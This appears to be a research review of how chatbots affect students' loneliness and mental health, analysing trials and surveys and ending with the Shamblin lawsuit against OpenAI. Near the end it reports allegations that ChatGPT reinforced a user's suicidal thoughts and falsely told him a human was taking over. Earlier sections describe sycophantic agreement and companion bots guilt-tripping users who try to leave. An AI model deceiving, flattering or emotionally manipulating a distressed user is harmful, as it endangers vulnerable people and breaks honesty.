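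The follow-up gives more reason for caution. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported considerably less AI use than the one-day group. Yet the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. The records varied widely and covered only ChatGPT, so people may have been telling the truth. But some may have overstated how much their AI use had changed, and they could also have overstated changes in their loneliness.

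By the end of the two weeks, 74% of the one-day group were still answering, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for missing answers, but these methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check. On the other hand, about a fifth of those who finished the 14 days had broken the rules at least once, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

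The sample also probably excluded students who cannot start an essay without a chatbot, because Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Going without AI might help such students more than it helped the participants, or it might just make them fall behind and panic, and the experiment cannot show which.

The participants' comments support displacement for only some of them. In the 14-day group, 42% of the written answers described little or no change in social life, about the same share as described an improvement, and 9% described mixed or worse experiences. Only about 8% explicitly mentioned asking people for help that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. A similar share mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, so part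 of the benefit may have come from less screen time rather than from the loss of AI in particular.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded the payments to participants, though the main finding is unflattering to ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues say that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

University students might react differently from these adults because they could more easily find someone to ask among classmates working on the same assignment. But a student who gives up ChatGPT alone may return to a Discord group that everyone else has left, and an experiment that takes AI away from scattered individuals cannot restore such a group. To measure the effect of losing these groups, researchers would need to randomize whole courses or halls of residence and count who talks to whom.

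### When the chatbot replaces nobody

Chatbots could also give students more time for other people. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 49% of British students said that AI had improved their student experience, particularly by saving time and improving their understanding. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI did not report working longer, and they saw more people. This offers little support for the idea that people generally spend the saved time with friends. However, the experiment lasted only two weeks, and adults with flexible tasks may have put off work that AI would have made quicker, which is harder for students with deadlines to do.

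The better argument for chatbots is that they can help students who would not otherwise have asked anyone. Some have jobs, children or long commutes and cannot come to office hours. Others can come but may have to wait. US colleges have, on average, one careers employee for every 2,263 students, according to Freeland Fisher. A student who asks a chatbot about internships at midnight may have had no adviser to ask instead.

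Other students are afraid to ask questions. Rhodes told The Markup that students avoid asking because they don't want to stand out, expect no reply or worry that they will seem not to belong. A chatbot lets them ask a question they think is stupid. Getting an answer might make it easier for them to speak up in the next seminar, but they might also never learn that most lecturers don't mind stupid questions.

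These students may also have the most to gain from meeting people. Hou and colleagues argue that first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, lose more when older students stop passing on the unwritten rules. In *Navigation & Guidance in the Age of AI* (2025), Freeland Fisher and Arsenault predict that chatbots will spread fastest where human help is hard to get. A college could use a chatbot to reach students its advisers never see, or as a reason not to hire more advisers.

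Lecturers can use chatbots in teaching without driving students away from class. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 7,200 students in which lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses. Exam scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the researchers found no detectable change in engagement, which they measured with records such as attendance, participation and completed homework.

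The estimate for engagement was imprecise, however, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.35 standard deviations to a rise of 0.20, and the records did not show whether students talked to each other after class. In interviews, about a quarter of the 25 lecturers who had used the tools noticed changes in how students used human support. One received fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits to office hours. The drop in emails may matter little, since questions about logistics rarely lead to a closer relationship. The effect of fewer visits is harder to judge, because students who come with a small question sometimes stay to ask a bigger one.

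Many students still want help from people with harder questions. WGU Labs surveyed 545 students at Western Governors University in September 2025 and found that they strongly preferred human help with complex academic problems. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), computing students at several institutions ranked AI below web search and friends as a source of help, and its earlier rise seemed to have levelled off. Students' ability to get help from people depends partly on whether their friends still answer questions themselves.

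## Whether talking to a chatbot eases or deepens loneliness

A student who feels lonely one evening may well feel better after half an hour of friendly conversation with a chatbot. But she might have felt better for longer if she had texted someone on her course.

### A fellow student or a chatbot

The two-week trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared these two options with each other and with writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC, the team, led by Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn, chose new students because starting university puts people at risk of loneliness.

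The chatbot, Sam, played an ideal friend who listened, told students their feelings made sense and checked in on them. Li (2025) says in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the team based Sam's support on principles from relationship science. Students in both texting groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and they exchanged about eight to ten messages a day on average.

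At the end of the trial, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. Those who had chatted with Sam did no better than those who had kept a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but according to Metko's summary in the newsletter BrainPost, only those with a human partner felt more positive or less isolated. Freeland Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the relief was "not durable enough to shift people's overall sense of loneliness over time."

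The students could keep using their chat rooms for another week. The share who kept texting their human partner was more than double the share who kept chatting with the chatbot, Sam. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of those with a human partner also exchanged contact details. Some of them may therefore have made a friend.

UBC cautions that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. With about 100 students per group, the smallest difference that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.4 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/100)). Adjusting for how lonely each student was at the start would improve the odds, but the trial could still have missed a small benefit or harm from Sam.

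The students with human partners also had the advantage of meeting their partners briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas (2026) raises this objection in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it did not, the trial would be a poor test of what chatbots can do. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start, so the trial provides little evidence about those who are.

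### Receiving support and giving it

Sam did less to relieve loneliness than the human partners did, even though the researchers found that its messages expressed more empathy. If receiving kindness were enough to reduce loneliness, the students who chatted with Sam should have benefited most.

Li's explanation is that people also need to give support. The students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, and Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back." Suppose a student texts her partner that she has failed a quiz. He replies that he failed it too and is dreading telling his parents, and she describes how she told hers. She gets sympathy and also helps him, whereas Sam would have consoled her without needing any help.

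The trial's results fit this explanation, but the trial did not test it. The researchers randomly assigned students to partners, but a human partner differs from Sam in many ways besides needing support. Petrova points out that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. A student may also value a message more when she knows its sender had other things to do.

Some companion chatbots do ask for care, for example by telling a user who is about to leave that they exist only for that person. De Freitas, who also led the study of how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes, argues that users can come to feel responsible for such a chatbot and may then give it some of the care they would otherwise give to friends. He predicts that, among people who get the same amount of comfort from a chatbot, those who feel guiltier about leaving it will see less of other people. Nobody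 has yet tested this prediction.

If De Freitas is right, people can support a chatbot, or at least feel that they do, without gaining what the UBC students gained from each other. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group a chatbot like Sam and the other half one that talks about its own troubles. If the second half became less lonely than the first, giving support would seem to help even when the recipient is a chatbot. If not, the benefit may depend on helping a real person in need.

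### Relief straight after a conversation

Other experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, at least briefly. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured people's loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after they spent 15 minutes on one of several activities.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
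| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. The fall in loneliness after YouTube was too small to distinguish from chance, but with 37 people the experiment could easily have missed a real one. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the study. They report similar results with those people included. When the chatbot posed as a human, they also excluded anyone who realized it was a chatbot, so the people in that row may differ from the rest.

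In a second experiment, 314 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week, while 362 others only answered the daily questions about loneliness. This chatbot could remember details from earlier conversations. On average, a session lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7, and the effect stayed about the same from the second day to the seventh.

The relief does not seem to have lasted until the next session. Loneliness before each chat averaged 36.6, no lower than in the comparison group, which averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among those who chatted. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions themselves may have felt like a form of care. De Freitas describes the benefit as acute rather than durable in his later paper.

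In a third experiment, the researchers assigned 1,381 people to the companion, to a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or to a basic program that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the basic program. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. A student who asks ChatGPT about her statistics homework probably gets little of this comfort, unless she also talks about her day.

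De Freitas and colleagues conclude that chatbots reduce loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, whereas Li stresses the chance to support someone else. Feeling heard may be enough to ease loneliness for an evening, but lasting relief might also depend on supporting someone else.

### Three or four weeks of daily chatting

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with social life) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

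Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game players did after one and two weeks. The gap was about half a point on a five-point scale and disappeared by the end of the study. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But they did not score better or worse on the social health questionnaire, so the improvement may have been mostly in how they saw their relationships.

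Guingrich and Graziano had about 77 people in each group by the end. By the same formula as before, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Their result makes a large effect over three weeks unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

In the four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, assigning people to text or voice, or to personal or impersonal topics, made no significant difference. But people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

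An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported small differences between the assigned groups. For example, people using voice appeared slightly less lonely than those using text. The researchers adjusted these results for time spent chatting, but the voice versions led people to chat longer. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can produce differences the assignment did not cause, so the later result is safer to rely on.

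Heavy use was also quite modest in this experiment. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the experiment had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

By far the largest trial did have such a comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 French adults took part and half were asked to have the conversations. That group enjoyed them but became lonelier and less satisfied with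 life than the others, and had more symptoms of low mood. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

The French trial by Fréget and colleagues is the best evidence so far that talking to AI about personal matters can make people lonelier. It also fits the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI assistants, mostly used for practical tasks, became slightly less lonely. The French result does not necessarily conflict with those of the smaller trials, which could have missed the same small harm. With about 6,000 people in each group, the French trial could detect a difference of around 0.05 standard deviations, roughly an eighth of the smallest difference the UBC trial could reliably detect. A statistically significant rise in loneliness in the French trial is therefore not necessarily a large one.

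The instruction to discuss personal matters may also have caused some of the harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out. But people can also ruminate when they write in a diary. Because the comparison group carried on as usual, the trial cannot separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of dwelling on personal matters every day for a month. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a journal would have helped separate the two.

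### Following people for a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial, wrote *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the 12-month study in which two measures of loneliness produced different results. They surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 2,149 people with an average age of 40. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel still more isolated four months after that.

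Only the first half of this pattern appeared on the broader measure of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that feeling connected to others is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily.

This is plausible, but the link may also be due to luck. Measuring loneliness in two ways gives researchers two chances to find a link, which makes a false positive more likely, especially in an exploratory analysis like this one.

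The study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues measured well-being rather than loneliness. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used Character.AI intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to tell it more about themselves, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had done both at the start.

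Intensive use of the chatbot in the first survey was linked to lower well-being a year later, but only indirectly. People who used it intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, and those who still did had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which seemed to explain most of the link.

The link through time with other people was weak. One standard deviation more intensive use in the second survey went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and one standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the difference that runs through time with others:

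0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

A difference of 0.02 standard deviations is too small to notice in one person's life. Zhang and colleagues describe it as evidence consistent with displacement, but they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether that time had fallen. Some users may have seen less of their friends because of the chatbot, and others may have turned to it because their friends had moved away.

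### How relief could lead to more loneliness

A chatbot could comfort a student every evening and still leave her lonelier by the end of term if that comfort makes her less likely to message a friend.

Suppose a student's loneliness is 40 on a 100-point scale, and an evening chat lowers it by 6 points until the next day, about as much as in the one-week experiment. Suppose also that on one evening in five she would otherwise have contacted a friend, and that each missed contact raises her usual level of loneliness by half a point. In eight weeks she misses about 11 contacts:

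40 + (11 × 0.5) = 45.5

She now begins each evening with a loneliness score of 45.5, and the chat still lowers it by 6 points, to 39.5. She is right that it helps every time, but she is now about as lonely after chatting as she used to be before it. A researcher would find relief by testing her before and after each chat, but harm by comparing September with November.

Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else, but should not replace better food. The comparison suggests that a chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on what it replaces. For example, a student who would not have contacted anyone loses no human contact by using a chatbot, so she gets relief without becoming lonelier.

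No study has yet followed people through the whole sequence, from taking comfort in a chatbot to having less contact with other people to becoming lonelier. The French trial comes closest, because participants enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and spent less time with friends. To test all of it, researchers would need to ask people each day how they felt after chatting and whom they had contacted since.

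### Other explanations for the same pattern

Studies could also find short-term relief and long-term harm even if chatbots had no lasting effect, partly because people choose how much to chat. Suppose 100 students use a chatbot that doesn't affect their loneliness. Twenty of them have a bad month, become 10 points lonelier and chat for ten minutes a day, while the other 80 stay as they were and chat for four. At the end, the heavy users are 10 points lonelier than the light users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove this difference, because the two groups started out equally lonely.

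This could explain the results for heavy users in Fang and colleagues' experiment and some findings from the longer studies. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events, which did not predict more chatbot use, but they could not ask about every smaller event, such as a friend who had stopped replying. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness and depression than those of similar people. But in interviews, users often said they had turned to AI companions after a loss or the breakdown of a relationship, which could have made their posts sadder with or without Replika.

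Dropouts can distort a study's results in either direction. In the one-week experiment, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. If those who left found the chats pointless, the chatbot would look more comforting than it was. However, De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included the dropouts.

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mainly because many had left the website where they were recruited. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who dropped out. If contented heavy users were especially likely to drop out, the remaining heavy users would make Character.AI look worse than it is. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure.

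The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Fifteen minutes of doing nothing made people lonelier, so almost any pleasant activity would seem to help by comparison. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which college students with a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely than students without one, and felt more connected to their university. The UBC trial instead compared Sam with a daily sentence and with a person. The table shows how much the comparisons vary.

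| Trial | Participants | Length | Chatbot users compared with | Loneliness among chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | Students | 2 weeks | Students writing a daily sentence | No clear difference |
| UBC | Students | 2 weeks | Students texting each other | Did not fall, unlike the other group's |
| Wellness companion | Students | 6 weeks | Students without the app | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults | 1 week | People answering daily questions | Lower just after chatting |
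| Guingrich and Graziano | Adults | 3 weeks | People playing word games | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Adults | 4 weeks | Users of other versions of ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Adults | 4 weeks | People carrying on as usual | Higher |

### Students and the very lonely

None of the evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness comes from trials with students. The American and British adults in these studies were typically in their thirties or forties, and the Character.AI users had a median age of 27 when they joined. Students may be less at risk because they live and study among people their own age, or more at risk because an evening spent with a chatbot in the first month of university could mean missing a chance to make friends.

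The two student trials found no harm, and one found a benefit. Hu's survey of Chinese vocational students also suggested a small benefit, since those who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely eight weeks later. But a semester may be too short for harm to appear, and Hu measured how supported students felt rather than how much they used chatbots.

Researchers know least about lonely students, who are the most likely to seek a chatbot's company. De Freitas reports that 90% of 1,006 surveyed students who used Replika were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Most students in the UBC trial rarely felt lonely. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier Character.AI study that found lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions.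 Yet Dunn told UBC that chatbots might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, because they have fewer chances to meet anyone. A trial with very lonely students could show whether chatbots help or harm them.

A chatbot might also help some of them approach other people. In another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

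## Students who turn to chatbots for mental health support

Some students want advice from a chatbot as well as company. A student who has had a panic attack may want to know what happened to her, what to do if it happens again, and whether she should see a doctor.

The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a survey of 2,020 Bath students, published in JMIR Mental Health in November 2026. One in four had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. They used it to get advice when distressed, to understand their mental health, or as a personal therapist or coach. More than a third of students with very low wellbeing had used it, and students with a declared disability were also more likely to have done so.

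Only 9.1% of the students invited took part, so the university must have invited about 22,000. The quarter of participants who reported using AI come to about 500 people, or 2.3% of everyone invited. The true figure would be 2.3% if none of the students who didn't respond used AI this way, and 93% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the estimate of one in four is reliable only if the students who responded resemble those who didn't. The researchers warn that their results may not represent students elsewhere in the UK, and are now surveying students at several universities.

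American surveys of young people give similar figures. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed adolescents and young adults, some of them still at school. According to Scimex's *Young people are using AI for mental health advice*, 22.2% of those over 18 had used generative AI for mental health advice. About two-thirds of users did so at least monthly, and 93% found the advice helpful.

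A similar survey a year later had 1,727 participants aged 12 to 21. In an interview, *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu, who led the survey, says the share using AI for mental health had risen from one in eight to almost one in five. Most had not told a parent or doctor.

Students in worse health seem to use chatbots more, both in Bath and in the US. Neuroscience News describes an analysis of 675 students at two American institutions, where those with more severe symptoms were more likely to turn to AI. Cindy Liu, who led the study, worries that the tools could replace human support, but adds that many students clearly find them useful.

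### Why students ask a chatbot

Many students who want help do not get it from a professional. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 80,000 US students in which 76% said they currently needed help with emotional or mental health problems, but only 38% had received support from a health professional in the past year. The main obstacles included lack of time, limited access, stigma and worries about confidentiality.

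Students may overestimate the stigma of seeking help. Only 7% said they would judge another student for it, yet 41% believed that others would judge them. Students who fear being judged can ask a chatbot instead, without finding out whether other students would judge them.

Chatbots are also cheap, and Yu points out that they need no appointment, work at any hour and rarely seem impatient, which matters most where clinicians are scarce. A student waiting weeks for a counselling appointment may have no other source of advice in the middle of the night. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* also cites perceived privacy as a reason for using chatbots, although messages to a chatbot do not have the confidentiality of a counselling session.

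*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (2026) lists uncertainty as another reason students hesitate to tell other people about distress. Some may not know whether a few bad weeks are serious enough for a counsellor. Others may not want to burden a friend who also has exams, or to bring up the same breakup again.

### Whether chatbots replace other help

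In a hypothetical survey, people who used chatbots for mental health were more likely than others to talk to friends and family, rather than less likely, as might be expected if chatbots replaced human support. They were no more likely than others to seek professional help.

The first result would be evidence against the simplest version of displacement, in which students who confide in a chatbot stop confiding in anyone else. But students in distress have more reason to talk to both people and chatbots, which could hide some displacement. The table shows how this could happen with 200 imaginary students.

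| Students | Chatbot users who talk to friends | Non-users who talk to friends |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 24 of 40 (60%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Not distressed | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All | 26 of 50 (52%) | 69 of 150 (46%) |

In this example, chatbot users talk to friends more often than non-users do overall, but less often than non-users who are equally distressed. The overall comparison is misleading because most of the chatbot users are distressed. Researchers can adjust for distress if they have measured it, but a short questionnaire will miss some of it.

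The result on professional help would also be hard to interpret. If people who use chatbots for their mental health tend to be more distressed, they should be seeing professionals more often than other people. If they aren't, chatbots might be replacing some appointments, or these people might have turned to chatbots because they couldn't get an appointment.

Some young people use both chatbots and professional help. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) describes Yu's second survey, in which adolescents who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health appeared more likely to use chatbots. A better test would follow students from the day they join a counselling waiting list and record whether those who start using a chatbot are more likely to give up their place.

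### What Replika users reported in 2021

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can help students in serious distress dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for more than a month.

Thirty of the students, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Eighteen percent described benefits like those of therapy, and 24% described positive changes in their lives. Students were more likely to say that Replika had encouraged contact with other people than that it had replaced such contact. Among those who had not mentioned suicide, 23% said it had encouraged contact, 8% said it had replaced contact, and 69% reported neither.

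The thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot be used to estimate how many suicides Replika prevented, because the survey had no control group. Maples and colleagues' "comparison group" was the other 976 Replika users, so they could not tell how similar students fared without the app. Without Replika, some of the thirty might have called a friend or a crisis line, while others might have had nobody to turn to.

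The sample also favoured students with good experiences of Replika. The researchers emailed people on a list of the app's users and accepted only those who had used it for more than a month, so students who had tried it, disliked it and left were less likely to be included, and students who had died could not respond. Even so, one participant described feeling dependent on Replika for their mental health. Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and call for further study.

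The Replika of 2021 also differed from the general-purpose chatbots that students use now. It combined a language model with scripts that clinical psychologists had written for common therapeutic conversations. If a user typed certain words about depression, suicide or abuse, it immediately referred them to human help, such as a crisis line. Some of the benefit may have come from these features.

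### A wellbeing app on three campuses

The loneliness result that De Freitas reports comes from a six-week trial of the wellbeing app Flourish by Cachia and colleagues. In the autumn of 2024 they recruited 486 undergraduates at two American universities and a community college. They randomly gave some students the app and put the others in a control group, on a waiting list with access only to their college's usual support.

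The app was meant to prevent problems, not treat illness. A student records her mood, talks briefly with a chatbot called Sunnie and receives a suggestion, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked students to use it at least twice a week. On average, they used it on about three and a half days a week, for a total of roughly 5 to 20 minutes.

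By the sixth week, students with the app rated their positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than the waiting-list group did. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one with the app would have the higher rating about 59% of the time. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster among students with the app. These students also gained in belonging and resilience, and avoided the small declines in mindfulness and general flourishing that occurred in the waiting-list group.

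The Flourish app made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general. Cachia and colleagues think this is because most of the students were not ill to begin with and they used the app lightly. That may be right, but it means the trial provides no evidence that Flourish helps students who are already depressed.

Even the listed benefits are less certain than they appear. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes and found a significant difference in trend over time for six. For each of the six, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between 2% and 5% of the time. A strict correction for testing twelve outcomes would lower the threshold to about 0.4%, and none of the six would pass. That correction is overly strict for outcomes as closely related as belonging and loneliness, and six results in the same direction are unlikely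 to all be due to chance, though any one of them could be.

Students on the waiting list also knew they didn't have the app. Those with the app may have felt better partly because they expected to, or because someone was paying attention to them. The trial could have tested this by giving the control group a different app.

Two of the researchers work for Flourish Science and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, advises the company, owns shares in it, and led the audit of companion apps in which Flourish did best. Researchers without ties to the company recruited the students and collected the data, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

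### Why these results say little about ChatGPT

People with diagnosed conditions have also benefited from a chatbot built for treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot with 106 Americans who had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or an eating disorder. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), symptoms improved more in participants who used Therabot than in those on a waiting list.

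A trial tests a whole product, including its instructions, its exercises and what it does when someone is in danger. The Flourish trial therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT helps students too, even though ChatGPT also runs on a large language model and often sounds just as sympathetic. Flourish uses several language models, and its developers built a routine around them that sends students back to other people. A student who tells ChatGPT that she feels worthless doesn't get that routine, even if the underlying model is similar.

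*A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention* distinguishes apps built to deliver structured psychological support, such as Woebot and Wysa, from general-purpose chatbots that people use for support even though they were not primarily designed for it. The Therabot researchers add that companion chatbots are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level symptoms.

The amount and kind of use also matter. The Flourish trial tested a few short exchanges a week, so its results may not apply to a student who talks to a chatbot for five hours at night, or who asks one for a diagnosis between questions about an essay. A result also may not hold after a company changes the model, as companies often do with general-purpose chatbots.

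Users' satisfaction doesn't show whether a chatbot's advice is good for them. Nearly all of the young Americans who had asked AI for advice found it helpful, but people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred a chatbot that took their side, even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A student may find an answer helpful because it calmed her down, because it was correct, or because it told her that she didn't need to see a doctor.

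The same caution applies in the other direction. If ChatGPT handles a crisis badly, that is poor evidence against Therabot.

### How a long conversation can fail someone in crisis

OpenAI has published an estimate of how often users talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Deseret News (2025) reports that, in a post on 27 October 2025, the company put the share of weekly users who "talk explicitly about potentially planning suicide" at 0.15%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

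0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

If students resembled other users, a university with 20,000 weekly ChatGPT users would have about 30 such people in any one week. The real number could be higher or lower, because OpenAI's figure covers all ages and countries. The figure also leaves out people who only hint at what they are thinking.

Suicidal thoughts are common among students with or without chatbots, and 11% of those in the American survey of 80,000 had considered suicide in the past year. The figure of 1.2 million is therefore not a count of people whom ChatGPT made suicidal. The chatbot's response is what matters, and a long conversation can go wrong in several ways.

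One risk is that the chatbot agrees with the student. If it takes her side in an argument with a flatmate, it may leave her owing an apology. If she is convinced that nobody would miss her, a sympathetic reply that accepts this could be dangerous. A counsellor would acknowledge the pain and question the belief. A chatbot can do this too, but it produces each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. After several hours of hopeless messages and sympathetic answers, the most natural continuation may be another reply in the same tone.

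Warning signs are also easy to miss when they are spread over an evening. A student might begin by mentioning a failed exam, say an hour later that she has stopped answering her friends, and then remark that next term won't matter. A filter that looks for explicit words might not flag any of these messages. A flatmate might notice that she hadn't eaten or left her room, but the chatbot receives only what she types.

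Even a chatbot that recognizes that a student is in danger may do little more than give her the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, which takes calls and texts. The number is useful, but she can ignore it and keep typing, and if the chatbot carries on as before, she has less reason to call. A friend could stay on the phone, come over or get someone else to help.

Companies say they have improved their safeguards. OpenAI's October post mentioned work with more than 170 mental health experts. Yu told Powell that evidence is lacking on how well AI companies are keeping their promises to install guardrails. The University of Bath lists poor responses in a crisis among the risks and has written guidance for its students on when to look for other help.

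### The lawsuit over Zane Shamblin's death

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old recent graduate of Texas A&M University, died by suicide on 25 July 2025 after an hours-long conversation with ChatGPT. His parents, Alicia and Kirk Shamblin, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles that November.

*Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (NBC Palm Springs, 2025) reports that CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of the son's messages with ChatGPT and found that the chatbot had repeatedly reinforced his suicidal thoughts. It reportedly gave him a crisis line number only after four and a half hours. His parents say he had struggled with depression and isolation.

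Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, sets out the lawsuit's claims on its page *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. The parents allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the version their son used, to remember earlier conversations, mirror his emotions and prolong his use, and that it drew him away from the people close to him. They also allege that the company bypassed safety testing. A law firm's summary, McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), includes a further allegation that ChatGPT falsely told him a human was taking over the conversation. If true, this would be worse than a weak referral, because he might have waited for help that was not coming.

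The parents' claims include wrongful death, a defective product and failure to warn users of its dangers. The parents also argue that deploying ChatGPT amounted to manslaughter under California law. Because the case is civil, they use this argument to support a claim of negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a law meant to protect people can count as negligence. They want damages and a court order against the company.

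In a brief first response, OpenAI described the seven lawsuits filed on 6 November 2025, including this one, as heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that records incidents involving technology companies.

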